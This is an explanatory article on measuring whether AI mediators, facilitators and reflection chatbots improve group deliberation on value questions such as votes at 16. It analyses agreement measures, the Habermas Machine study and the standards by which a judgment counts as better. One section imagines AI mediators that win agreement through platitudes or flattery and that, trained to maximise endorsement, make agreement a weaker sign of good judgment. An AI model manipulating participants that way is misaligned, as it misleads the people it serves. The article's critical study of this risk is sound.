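# Measuring whether AI-facilitated deliberation improves a group's value judgments

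## What AI does in a deliberation and what can be measured

AI-facilitated deliberation is the use of artificial intelligence to help a group of people talk through a contested question before they judge it. It has its roots in deliberative democracy, whose supporters hold that citizens should work out common problems through reasoned exchange among equals, and not by voting alone. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists deliberative democracy among the most influential conceptions of democracy in political theory. Such exchanges are expensive to organise. A citizens' assembly typically seats between 50 and 200 people (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position*), and trained facilitators add to the cost. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now draft a group's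 conclusions, chair its discussion or question its members beforehand at little cost per person. Researchers need to measure whether this improves the group's judgments or only makes people readier to agree, and what they find depends a good deal on what they record and when.

### Deliberation and value judgments

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before judging a shared question. Behrendt and colleagues describe it along four dimensions: rationality (people back their positions with logic and evidence), civility (they treat each other with respect), interactivity (they listen and respond) and equality (everyone has the same opportunity to take part). A show of hands provides equality but little of the other three. Enríquez and colleagues say deliberation differs from counting preferences because people reflect, justify themselves to one another, and may change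 what they want.

A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, right or worth prioritising, as opposed to a purely factual belief. Most political questions involve both. One example is whether the voting age should be 16, a question from the set that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, compiled for groups in the United Kingdom. People disagree partly about facts, such as whether 16-year-olds know less about politics than older voters and whether casting a first vote early forms a lasting habit. According to a column in PoliticsHome, many publications repeated the claim about habit, usually citing Austria, without mentioning a later correction to the research, after which the effect appears not to exist. Anyone who supported votes at 16 for that reason alone had made a mistake that evidence could correct.

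Other parts of the dispute are evaluative, and no survey could settle them. Examples are whether people who pay tax deserve a vote, how much political knowledge a citizen ought to have before voting, and whether it is worse to shut out a capable 16-year-old or to admit an unready one. A single argument often contains both kinds of claim. In *Should the voting age be lowered to sixteen?*, Chan and Clayton (2006) argue from nationally representative surveys that young people are to a significant degree less politically mature than older people, and conclude that the voting age should stay where it is. The surveys are evidence about maturity, but the conclusion also needs the premise that maturity ought to decide who votes. A reader can accept every survey figure and still reject that premise, perhaps because nobody proposes to take the vote away from immature adults.

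In *Beyond anecdotes on lowering the voting age*, Eichhorn (2018) criticized members of the House of Commons for relying on normative points and failing to engage with recent research when they debated the voting age in November 2017. If a group corrected this failure, an outsider could verify the improvement by comparing the group's beliefs with the published evidence. But value judgments have no agreed correct answers, so researchers rely on indirect signs of improvement, and their conclusions can depend on which signs they choose.

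### Three roles for AI

Enríquez and colleagues divide an online deliberation into four stages: input, where participants state their first views; reflection, where they think them over; exchange, where they argue with one another; and synthesis, where their contributions are combined. AI can assist at every stage, but the experiments most relevant here involve three roles.

An AI mediator uses participants' views to write statements meant to be acceptable to all of them. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, for instance, drafts a group statement from the private opinions of about five people and revises it in response to their criticisms. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that such a mediator does not manage a conversation. In the protocol they discuss, the participants never address each other directly.

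An AI facilitator manages the turns, prompts and timing of a discussion but does not write its conclusions. In *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, Mendelson, Siu and colleagues (2026) used a Stanford University platform for video discussions among groups of eight to ten people. The platform controlled the speaking queue, nudged people who had not volunteered to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil. The study, in six middle-income countries, followed Deliberative Polling, James Fishkin's method of surveying a representative sample before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion.

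An AI reflection partner talks with one person before the group meets. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how someone with a different view might argue. Its instructions required it to stay neutral and reply in two or three sentences. It had no web search, so when participants asked for a fact, it suggested they look it up. Tessler and colleagues (2026) imagine a more active assistant that would also teach people about the topic and counter misinformation, but they warn that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which increases the risk of manipulation.

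These roles overlap. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three people five minutes at a time to discuss how to divide a charity budget, with $7,200 of real money at stake across the experiments. One of their facilitators mainly summarised, which is close to what a mediator does. A facilitator can also influence a conclusion it does not write. In these experiments, facilitation shifted the allocations to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, but it did not significantly increase agreement within groups.

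### Six points of measurement

Researchers can collect evidence at six points in a deliberation, and each of them serves a different concept.

| Point | What researchers collect | Concept it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Views before | Ratings of the question, sometimes with reasons | The baseline for opinion change, and the identity of the dissenting minority (here, those who hold the less common position at the start) |
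| The talk itself | Transcripts and counts of who spoke | Discourse quality, for example on the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a coding scheme that scores contributions for justification, respect and constructiveness |
| The text produced | Participants' ratings of the consensus statement, the text that is supposed to express the group's common ground | Endorsement, meaning how far each participant agrees with the statement |
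| Views just after | The same ratings again, with questions about the process | Opinion change, agreement within the group and perceived fairness; also the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), a measure of whether people who share reasons also share policy preferences, and the reverse |
| Views months later | The same ratings once more | Persistence, the share of an opinion shift that remains |
| Judgments by outsiders | Ratings from people who took no part | The quality of a statement or a judgment, separate from participants' satisfaction with it |

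Survey questions can prompt reflection, so Li and colleagues began by asking participants only for their position on the policy, and left questions about certainty and empathy until after the reflection stage. They measured positions before reflection, after it, and after the group discussion. Over the whole session, participants moved by almost the same average distance on a seven-point scale whether they had reflected with the chatbot (0.73 points), reflected alone in writing (0.76) or watched an irrelevant video (0.79). During the reflection stage, however, the chatbot users moved by 0.42 points, compared with 0.30 for the writers and 0.24 for the video watchers. The video watchers then moved further than the chatbot users during the discussion. With only the first and last surveys, the researchers would have concluded that the chatbot made no difference to how opinions moved.

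Participants' reports of a discussion may also differ from what happened in it. Parisi and colleagues found that people who preferred the AI facilitator most often cited inclusiveness, yet participation under it was no more equal on any of the researchers' transcript or survey measures. This is a good reason to keep transcripts. Transcripts don't help with a mediator like the Habermas Machine, though, because participants only submit private opinions and criticisms, which leaves no exchanges between them to score for how well people respond to each other.

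Tessler and colleagues (2026) distinguish quality of process, such as whether people give reasons, from quality of outcome, such as whether views within a group fit together consistently. The DQI measures process and the DRI measures outcome. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other, since people can argue courteously and well and still leave with views that don't fit together.

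The measurement that researchers most easily leave out is a follow-up months later. The Habermas Machine study, the reflection study and the charity study all took their final survey at the end of the session, so they can't show whether any changes lasted. Judgments by outsiders are easier to find. Tessler and colleagues asked 155 people outside the Habermas Machine groups to compare statements by the AI with statements by human mediators. Li and colleagues had a language model score the discussion messages and checked its scores against human scores on a random sample of 108. Outsiders have an advantage because they haven't spent an hour reaching agreement and so have no stake in it. But on a value question they bring their own values, and a panel that happens to favour votes at 16 may find the arguments on that side more reasonable.

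### Rating scales, randomised comparison and effect size

Researchers usually record views on a rating scale. On a seven-point scale, 1 means "strongly disagree", 4 is neutral and 7 means "strongly agree". Mendelson and colleagues used a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support). Averaging such ratings is convenient, but it treats every step as the same size. This is questionable because on the seven-point scale, someone who moves from 3 to 5 has switched from disagreeing to agreeing, while someone who moves from 5 to 7 already agreed and now agrees more strongly.

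A difference between people who used an AI system and people who did not could reflect who chose to use it. In a randomised comparison, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the people in each condition are alike on average in everything else. Li and colleagues assigned their participants at random, and their final sample was 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The group is the right unit to count when the outcome is the quality of a shared discussion, because its members influence one another and their contributions are not independent.

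What the comparison group does matters as much as the randomisation. The participants who reflected alone saw the same questions as those who used the chatbot, so a difference between the two groups suggests an effect of the conversation with the chatbot rather than of reflection in general. Mendelson and colleagues randomised 2,419 people either to about ten hours of deliberation or to the surveys alone. Their comparison tests the briefing materials, expert panels and AI-run discussions as a single package, so it cannot show how much, if anything, the AI contributed.

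An effect size expresses how large a difference is. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, where the standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their mean and "pooled" means combined across the two groups:

*d* = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Suppose the average rating is 4.9 among people who used an AI system and 4.5 among people who didn't, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.3. Then *d* is 0.4 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.31. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare studies that use different rating scales, but it also means that the same gap of 0.4 produces a larger *d* in a sample whose ratings vary less.

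Li and colleagues report an effect of 0.31 on the DQI for groups whose members had used the chatbot, compared with groups that had watched the video and done no reflection. 61.8% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, where no effect would have given 50%. The improvement is modest, and nearly four in ten chatbot groups did no better than the median video group. The unadjusted *p*-value was .009, which means that if the chatbot made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in roughly one experiment in a hundred. These results measure the quality of the talk, not whether the groups judged the policies better, and the researchers expressly decline to treat a change of belief as good or bad in itself.

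### A group of five

The calculations use a hypothetical group of five people considering whether the voting age should be 16. Each person rates the proposal from 1 to 7 before and after an hour with an AI mediator.

| Member | Main reason at the start | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | People who work and pay tax should have a say | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | Voting early forms a lasting habit | 5 | 6 |
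| Carla | The young live longest with today's decisions | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | Too few 16-year-olds follow politics | 3 | 5 |
| Ewan | The vote should come with full adult responsibilities | 2 | 5 |

At the start, three of the five people agree and two disagree. The group agreement index, which Tessler and colleagues used in the Habermas Machine study, is the gap in percentage points between the shares of a group on the two sides of a question. Here it rises from 20 (60% against 40%) to 100, because all five end up on the same side. The average rating rises from 4.2 to 5.4, and most of that rise comes from Dev and Ewan, the two who disagreed at the start.

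The ratings do not show why anyone moved. Dev may have met an argument he had never considered, or he may have grown tired of holding out against a majority, and he would circle the same 5 in either case. Ben is more confident than before because of the claim about habit, which the corrected research does not support. Even if all five now agree, we would need to know more than their ratings before saying that their judgment had improved.

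## Why agreement is not the same as improvement

The five people discussing votes at 16 went from a three-two split to full agreement. Researchers can easily measure this change in several ways, but it is harder to explain why more agreement should count as an improvement.

### Measures of agreement

For the group agreement index, researchers count anyone who agrees or disagrees with the proposal to any extent:

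group agreement index = | % who agree − % who disagree |

In a group of five, a 3–2 split gives 20, a 4–1 split 60 and a 5–0 result 100. People who choose the neutral point count towards the size of the group but towards neither side, so four in favour and one neutral gives 80. Three in favour and two neutral gives 60, the same as four in favour and one firmly against.

In groups this small, one person switching sides can change the index a lot. If someone in a 3–2 group joins the majority, the index rises by 40 points. Tessler and colleagues found an average rise of about eight points after sessions with the Habermas Machine. The average would rise by the same amount if one person made that switch in one of every five groups and nobody else changed position.

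The unanimity rate is the share of groups in which every member is on the same side. In the first of the study's three main cohorts, it rose from 22.8% before deliberation to 38.6% after. The groups that started out unanimous did so because five like-minded people happened to be in the same group.

The spread of ratings is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the group's mean. In the group of five, the spread falls from 1.47 (ratings of 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2) to 0.49 (ratings of 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5). Spread and the index can rank groups differently. Ratings of 7, 7, 5, 5 and 5 are unanimous, but their spread of 0.98 is larger than the 0.80 for ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3, which include a dissenter.

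Mean endorsement is the average rating of the consensus statement, not the original proposal. Suppose the five members rate their statement 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group agreement index | 60 − 40 = 20 | 100 − 0 = 100 |
| Unanimous | No | Yes |
| Spread of ratings | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| Mean endorsement | No statement yet | 28 ÷ 5 = 5.6 |

An average can hide a dissenter. Five ratings of 6 have a mean of 6, and so do four ratings of 7 and one of 2.

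### Three ways to get from 20 to 100

Dev and Ewan produced the whole rise in the index, and there are at least three stories about how they did it.

They may have reasoned well. Dev opposed the change because too few 16-year-olds follow politics. Suppose the mediator's draft includes Carla's question about whether he would take the vote from 40-year-olds who ignore politics. He would not, and he realises that interest in politics was never his test for having a vote. Ewan wanted the vote to come with full adult responsibilities, but he reads in the draft that different responsibilities begin at different ages. In England, a child can be prosecuted at 10 and a teenager can drive at 17. He decides that no single age meets his condition.

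They may also have conformed. The first draft shows that most of the group favours the change. Dev has spent 50 minutes in the minority and would like to finish, and Ewan does not want to be the only holdout. Each circles 5 but would have circled 3 if the majority had opposed the change.

Or the statement may have been too vague to reject. Suppose it reads, "The voting age should come down to 16 once young people are properly prepared." Ana takes "properly prepared" to mean a few lessons at school. Dev takes it to mean a test of political knowledge, and Ewan thinks it means that 16-year-olds should first take on the legal duties of adults. With that sentence in mind, all five agree that the voting age should be 16. They still disagree about the same things, but now as a dispute over what "properly prepared" means, which no rating scale will detect.

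### The argument from agreement to improvement

There is a serious argument for treating agreement as a good sign. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* is one of many works that model democratic deliberation on a discussion that is both rational and egalitarian, in which people communicate with the aim of reaching a consensus (*Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy*, 1998). The designers of the Habermas Machine cite Jürgen Habermas for the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Written out in steps, the argument is:

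1. The participants are free and equal, so nobody can threaten, pay or outrank anyone else.
2. Among free and equal people, only reasons change minds.
3. Better reasons change more minds than worse ones.
4. Therefore, when a group converges, it has probably converged on the position with the better reasons behind it.

People who make the argument often leave out the third step, although the conclusion depends on it.

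The Habermas Machine goes some way towards making participants free and equal. They write in private, and the system chooses between draft statements by simulating an election in which each person's predicted vote has the same weight. But equal weight helps people less if the system predicts their views badly. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that this could happen to people who struggle to put their opinions into words or who write in non-standard English. Participants also had no say in which questions they discussed. A language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers then removed any they thought likely to provoke offensive comments.

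The Habermas Machine study offers some evidence on whether only reasons change minds. In 75 groups, participants rated one another's written opinions but never saw a group statement, and their agreement index did not change. This counts against the simplest form of conformity, in which people learn what the others think and go along with it. But the opinions usually included justifications, so reading one another's reasons did not increase agreement either. The mediated process did, perhaps because of how the statements combined the arguments, the effort of writing critiques, or just the wording. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

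The direction of movement is also ambiguous. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%. Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would good reasoning if majorities more often had the better case. Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many of a group's statements leaned towards the majority and how far its members moved that way. Repeated exposure to majority-leaning statements is therefore probably not the explanation, though people may realize they are outnumbered after reading a single draft.

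The best evidence that people converge because of reasons comes from the study's virtual citizens' assembly, in which separate groups drawn from a representative sample of 200 people considered the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, which is hard to attribute to conformity because supporters started as less than half of the sample. But one AI system wrote the statements for every group, so a slant in its writing could have pushed them all the same way. The researchers tested for this and found no significant effect, but that doesn't rule out a slant, and the analysis of the shifts was exploratory.

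The third step, that better reasons change more minds, has two problems. The first is a practical one, that people can only weigh the reasons they know of. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and its citizens' assembly left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. If nobody in the group of five knows about the correction to the research on voting habits, Ben's argument may well be the most persuasive one available, and the group will converge on it.

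The other problem is logical. If a "better reason" just means one that persuades free and equal people, the third step is true by definition, and the conclusion is only that the group converged on whatever persuaded it. If "better" means something else, we need a way other than agreement to identify the better reasons before we can check whether people follow them.

### Two imaginary mediators

An AI mediator could achieve perfect mean endorsement by writing only platitudes. It might tell the group of five, "We all want young people to flourish and our democracy to be fair," and everyone would rate this 7. The statement is probably true and nobody has been pressured, but each member's view on votes at 16 is unchanged. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements, although they found the statements informative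 in groups of five.

Researchers can guard against platitudes by asking whether any member would have rejected the final statement at the start. If none would have, endorsing it at the end is no sign that anyone's view has changed. One result from the Habermas Machine study suggests this check is worthwhile. Participants said their view had not changed in 60.3% of discussions, and in 66.6% they chose the final group opinion over their own original text as the best expression of their view. In at least a quarter of discussions, then, people reported no change but still preferred the group's text. That text may have expressed their unchanged view better than they had, or it may have been broad enough to include it.

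A mediator could also persuade by charm. It could tell each person what they like to hear, complimenting Ewan on his sense of responsibility and telling Dev that thoughtful people tend to come round on this issue. All five might then support a precise proposal, with a date and a list of elections. But the same charm could have produced unanimous support for keeping the voting age at 18. Asking what the statement rules out would not reveal this problem, because such a specific proposal rules out a great deal.

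A mediator can get better at producing agreement while each agreement becomes weaker evidence of a good judgment. Suppose a mediator handles 100 conclusions that the reasons support well and 100 that they support badly. It achieves unanimity on 60 of the good conclusions and 20 of the bad ones, so a unanimous conclusion has a 75% chance of being good (60 of 80). Its developers then train it to win more agreement, and it succeeds with 90 of the good conclusions and 60 of the bad. The chance drops to 60% (90 of 150). A charming mediator that succeeds with 90 of each lowers the chance to 50%, the same as for a conclusion picked at random.

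An AI system might have this effect without flattering anyone. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra notes that participants rated the AI's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. He worries that people who believe a statement is neutral will examine it less critically. If so, trust in the mediator would increase agreement with bad drafts as well as good ones.

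### Four standards of a better judgment

If agreement isn't the standard, something else has to be. Philosophers and political theorists have defended at least four candidates.

**Fair procedure.** Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. The philosopher Joshua Cohen holds that outcomes are democratically legitimate if and only if they could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. Both standards concern whether people could agree under these conditions, not how many actually did. Cohen expects that even an ideal deliberation will sometimes have to end in a majority vote. On this view, a group improves its judgment by reaching it through a better process, in which people give more reasons and fewer are shut out.

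**Correctness independent of the procedure.** David Estlund objects that fairness can't be all that matters, since tossing a coin between two laws is perfectly fair and hardly anyone would want to be governed that way. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure tends to get things right, by a standard that does not depend on the procedure. He compares this to a jury, whose verdict binds even when it is mistaken. Hélène Landemore argues that large and diverse groups are likely to find better answers because their members notice different things. But for a question such as the voting age, nobody has a known correct answer to check the group's decision against. Estlund replies that we can judge a procedure by how well it avoids outcomes that almost any view would count as disasters, such as famine and genocide. That test may work for whole political systems, but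 it is little help in judging whether an hour of deliberation improved the views of a group of five.

**Coherence after reflection.** A person reaches what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium by comparing her general principles with her judgments about particular cases and revising whichever she is less sure of, until they fit together. Dev begins with the principle that people who ignore politics should not vote and the judgment that an uninterested 40-year-old should keep the vote. He has to give one of them up, and under Rawls's method it could be either. He could end up opposing votes at 16 more strongly than before and still have improved his view. But a thoroughly prejudiced person can also be coherent. Rawls tried to limit this problem by starting from judgments people make calmly and without a personal stake, and by asking them to consider rival theories.

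**Agreement about what is in dispute.** *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) proposes that people should keep differing in their values, beliefs and preferences while agreeing at a higher level, called meta-consensus. It has three forms. Normative meta-consensus means accepting that the other side's values are legitimate. Epistemic meta-consensus means accepting that its factual beliefs are credible, and preference meta-consensus means agreeing on what the options are and how they relate to one another. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) treats meta-consensus as an outcome that deliberation should produce, along with consistency between people's reasons and preferences, which the DRI attempts to measure.

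Preference meta-consensus can have a practical effect without anyone changing sides. Suppose the group adds a third option, votes at 16 in local elections only, and the members rank the options like this:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | All elections | No change | Local only |
| Carla | Local only | All elections | No change |
| Dev, Ewan | No change | Local only | All elections |

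In pairwise votes, "all elections" beats "no change" by 3 to 2, "no change" beats "local only" by 4 to 1, and "local only" beats "all elections" by 3 to 2. Every option loses to another, so the result depends on which vote comes last. This happens because Ana and Ben regard a local vote as an insult and would prefer no change. Suppose discussion persuades them to see it as a step between the other two options, so they now rank it second. "Local only" then beats both alternatives by 3 to 2, and the group has a stable winner. No one's first choice has changed, and the group agreement index on the original question of votes at 16 in all elections is still 20.

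Two groups can rank in opposite orders under these standards. Suppose 16 is the right voting age. The first group goes through a fair process and unanimously supports votes at 16, largely because of Ben's false claim about habit. The second group follows the same rules but comes across the correction. Ben, who had relied on the claim, changes sides, and the group ends up 3–2 against. Its members have thought through their positions and accept that their opponents have legitimate concerns.

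| Standard | Unanimous group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Group agreement index | 100 | 20 |
| Fair procedure | Passes | Passes |
| Correct decision | Right | Wrong |
| Reflective equilibrium | Fails, because the view rests on a claim its members would drop if they checked it | Passes |
| Meta-consensus | Not shown | Passes |

If the right voting age is 18, the verdicts on correctness swap and the other rows stay the same. Estlund judges procedures by their general tendency, and a process that exposes false claims will probably do better over many decisions. He could therefore prefer the second group's process even though that group got this decision wrong. Anyone who says that AI improved a group's judgment is relying on one of these standards and should say which.

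### Do AI mediators overvalue agreement?

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine is built to favor agreement. By his account, the design does not allow a deliberation to end without an explicit agreement, or with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable, so a session that produced no agreement would count as a failure of the machine.

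Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers have misread Habermas. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". He does require people to enter a discussion open to reaching agreement, because someone who only wants to impose a view is not really arguing with anyone. Palomo Hernández adds that for Habermas the result of a discussion must remain open to challenge (fallibility), and so must its topics and rules (reflexivity). He sees neither in a process that ends with a winning statement and a final rating. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic to AI in deliberation, but he also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce.

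The designers, Tessler and colleagues, anticipated part of this problem. They point out that a group statement need not express a single view, because people may endorse it for fairly reporting where the group ended up, including what the designers call "settled disagreement". In the later essay, Tessler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a statement that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another, which could set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. They say that AI should not force differing opinions into a single perspective. They also use the word "meta-consensus" to mean that participants accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, which is different from Dryzek and Niemeyer's use of the word.

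This reply answers the claim that the machine can't end in disagreement. The machine always returns a text, but the text can describe a split. That makes endorsement harder to interpret, however. If Ewan gives a statement a 6 because it records his objection accurately, his rating doesn't mean the same thing as Ana's 6, which she gave because she supports votes at 16. Researchers can separate the two by reading endorsement together with the agreement index. High endorsement with an unchanged index suggests that people accept a description of their disagreement. When both rise, people have moved closer on the question itself. The designers presented the rise in the index as a success that left groups "less divided", so Palomo Hernández has some grounds for thinking that they wanted convergence.

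Sætra's main complaint, in Communications of the ACM, is that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust and understand one another. He argues that deliberation is a social process, and that without such measures it is hard to tell whether the machine fosters democratic engagement or creates "the illusion of consensus". Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that people who never meet have little chance to build trust. They report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, which partly answers one of his questions. They regard it as an open empirical question whether trust is necessary for a good proposal or for people to stand by it later. Sætra is right that these outcomes deserve measurement, but they would not settle whether a judgment has improved, because people can respect one another and still share a mistake.

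### Agora: similar support, weaker statements

An experiment with students gives some direct evidence that a policy's level of support can differ from its quality. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built an online tool where users practise writing policies that many people can accept. An AI system first interviewed 90 US residents about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic to foreign applicants. When a student drafts a policy, a language model reads the interview transcripts and predicts how far each interviewee would support it, from 0 to 100. The student can then revise the draft and try again.

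The researchers randomly assigned 44 university students to two versions of the tool. One showed the predicted support and let students click on each interviewee to hear 60 to 90 seconds of that person's own words. The other showed only how support was distributed, with anonymous icons. The researchers told both groups to maximise support. Students received $10 for taking part, and those whose policies won the most support received a $50 bonus.

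Each statement's score combines four ratings: validity (*V*, 0 or 1), which filters out entries not made in good faith; specificity (*S*, 0 to 3); justification (*J*, 0 to 2); and acknowledgment of other perspectives (*P*, 0 or 1).

*Q* = *V* × (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*) ÷ 3

For example, a proposal might set a $15 minimum wage with a lower rate for small firms, give one incomplete reason, and mention the worries of small employers. With *V* = 1, *S* = 3, *J* = 1 and *P* = 1, it scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.83. "Wages should be fair and reflect local conditions" gives only a general direction, so it scores (1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.11.

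In both conditions, average predicted support rose from about 50% to roughly 70 to 75%. Average quality was 0.46 for students who could hear the interviewees and 0.35 for those who could not, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .053). Students who could hear the interviewees scored clearly higher on acknowledging other perspectives (an average of 0.59 versus 0.31), which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gap in quality. The two groups hardly differed in specificity or justification.

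Interviews with 12 of the students help explain how the weaker statements won as much support. One student without access to the voices described trying to sound neutral by "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning", and admitted trying more to "convolute the statement" than to consider other points of view. This is close to the strategy of the mediator that writes platitudes, and the tool encouraged it by rewarding only support. Some students with the full tool noticed the same incentive, and one concluded that saying less seemed to work better.

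The study is small, and its measure of support is a model's prediction. The model matched the interviewees' stated positions on the two original policies 82% of the time, but the interviewees never rated the students' own drafts, so the model may have predicted more support for some of the vague wording than they would have given. A language model also scored the quality of the statements, and the researchers had compared it with human coders on only 12 examples. Students who heard other people's perspectives mentioned them more often, which is not very surprising. The quality score is also limited because a precise, well-argued policy that acknowledges its critics would score 1.0 even if it set the minimum wage at a harmful level.

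## AI-written consensus statements compared with human-written ones

The best-known evidence on whether an AI mediator can write a consensus statement as well as a person comes from the Habermas Machine study. In one of seven experiments that Tessler and colleagues ran in 2023, the machine and human mediators wrote statements for the same groups, and participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends largely on who the human mediators were and what the researchers had trained the machine to do.

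### How the machine writes a statement

The Habermas Machine imitates a caucus mediator, who meets each party to a dispute in private and then proposes something that all of them might accept. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion was 65 words long and usually gave both a position and a justification.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
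3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. The machine combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, and the winner becomes a group statement. It repeats this to produce several statements.
5. Participants rate and rank those statements, and their real rankings decide which one goes forward.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
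7. The machine repeats the procedure with the critiques added. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revision.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The writing model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the prediction model has 1.4 billion. Their training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. The researchers trained the writing model on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality, and the prediction model mainly on how participants had ranked statements.

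The predictor gives every candidate a score for each participant. The researchers trained it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(person prefers *x* to *y*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of *x* − score of *y*))

In the group of five considering votes at 16, if one draft scores 1.2 for Dev and another scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted chance that he prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.45), or 69%. Training adjusts the scores until such probabilities fit real participants' choices. The simulated election then uses only the order of the scores, so Dev's predicted ballot lists the first draft above the second.

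Suppose there are three candidates. "Full" supports votes at 16 in all elections, "Trial" supports trying it in local elections first, and "Keep" supports leaving the age at 18 and setting up a youth council. The predicted ballots are:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | Full | Trial | Keep |
| Carla | Trial | Full | Keep |
| Dev | Trial | Keep | Full |
| Ewan | Keep | Trial | Full |

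"Full" and "Trial" each get two first-choice votes. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs and elects any candidate that beats all the others. "Trial" beats "Full" by 3 to 2 and "Keep" by 4 to 1, so it wins.

The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, which a language model writing 16 drafts is likely to produce. Suppose the model writes a second version of "Trial" in slightly different words, everyone ranks the two versions next to each other, and Dev prefers the new one. If only first choices counted, Carla and Dev would split their support and "Full" would win. Under the Schulze method, both versions still beat "Full" by 3 to 2, so one of them wins.

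*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences among the candidate drafts instead of asking for them. This spares participants from reading dozens of drafts. Their real votes in step 5 are a partial check on the predictions, but participants never see the drafts that lost in the simulation, so they can't vote for a good one that was wrongly eliminated.

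Tessler and colleagues tested versions of the machine with parts removed. In a later essay (2026), they report that the predicted election, meaning the predictor and the vote count together, contributed more than the writing or any other part to producing statements that groups endorsed.

### Seventy-five groups with a human mediator

For the human comparison, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received instructions on writing an effective group statement. They also earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred, which could add roughly 50% to their base pay. Each group considered four questions. For each one, the other members ranked and rated two statements, one by the mediator and one by the machine. Nobody wrote critiques in this experiment.

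Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons and the mediator's in 44%. A statistical model that allows for differences between participants estimated the probability of preferring the machine's statement at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) misreports the 56% as a share of participants, but the same person could prefer the machine's statement on three questions and the mediator's on the fourth.

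Participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly (odds ratio 1.36) and rated their quality higher (odds ratio 1.54). The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the participants would choose "agree" or "strongly agree" for a human mediator's statement, the odds are 1. The odds for the machine's statement would then be 1.36, meaning that 58% of participants (1.36 ÷ 2.36) would choose one of those answers. The same calculation for quality gives 61%. Dividing the logarithm of an odds ratio by 1.81 gives a rough equivalent of Cohen's *d*, which is 0.17 for endorsement and 0.24 for quality. These advantages are small, but the experiment was large enough to establish them firmly.

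Some of the advantage may come from length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had refined their methods over several pilot tests to encourage mediators to write more. Length affected participants' rankings, endorsement and quality ratings of the statements. When the researchers controlled for length, the machine still led in endorsement. They don't report the same check for rankings or quality in the main article, so it's less clear how much of those leads length explains.

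The researchers also asked 155 people from outside the groups to rate the statements on nine dimensions.

| Dimension | Outside raters' judgment | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Machine higher | .001 |
| Illogical | Machine lower | .022 |
| Represents the writer's own opinion | Machine lower | .028 |
| Captures the majority's perspective | Machine higher | .037 |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No significant difference | |
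| Includes the minority's view | No significant difference | |
| Polarising | No significant difference | |

Running nine tests gives a fair chance of at least one *p*-value below .05 by luck. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving .0056 (.05 ÷ 9), and only the *p*-value for clarity and informativeness is below that.

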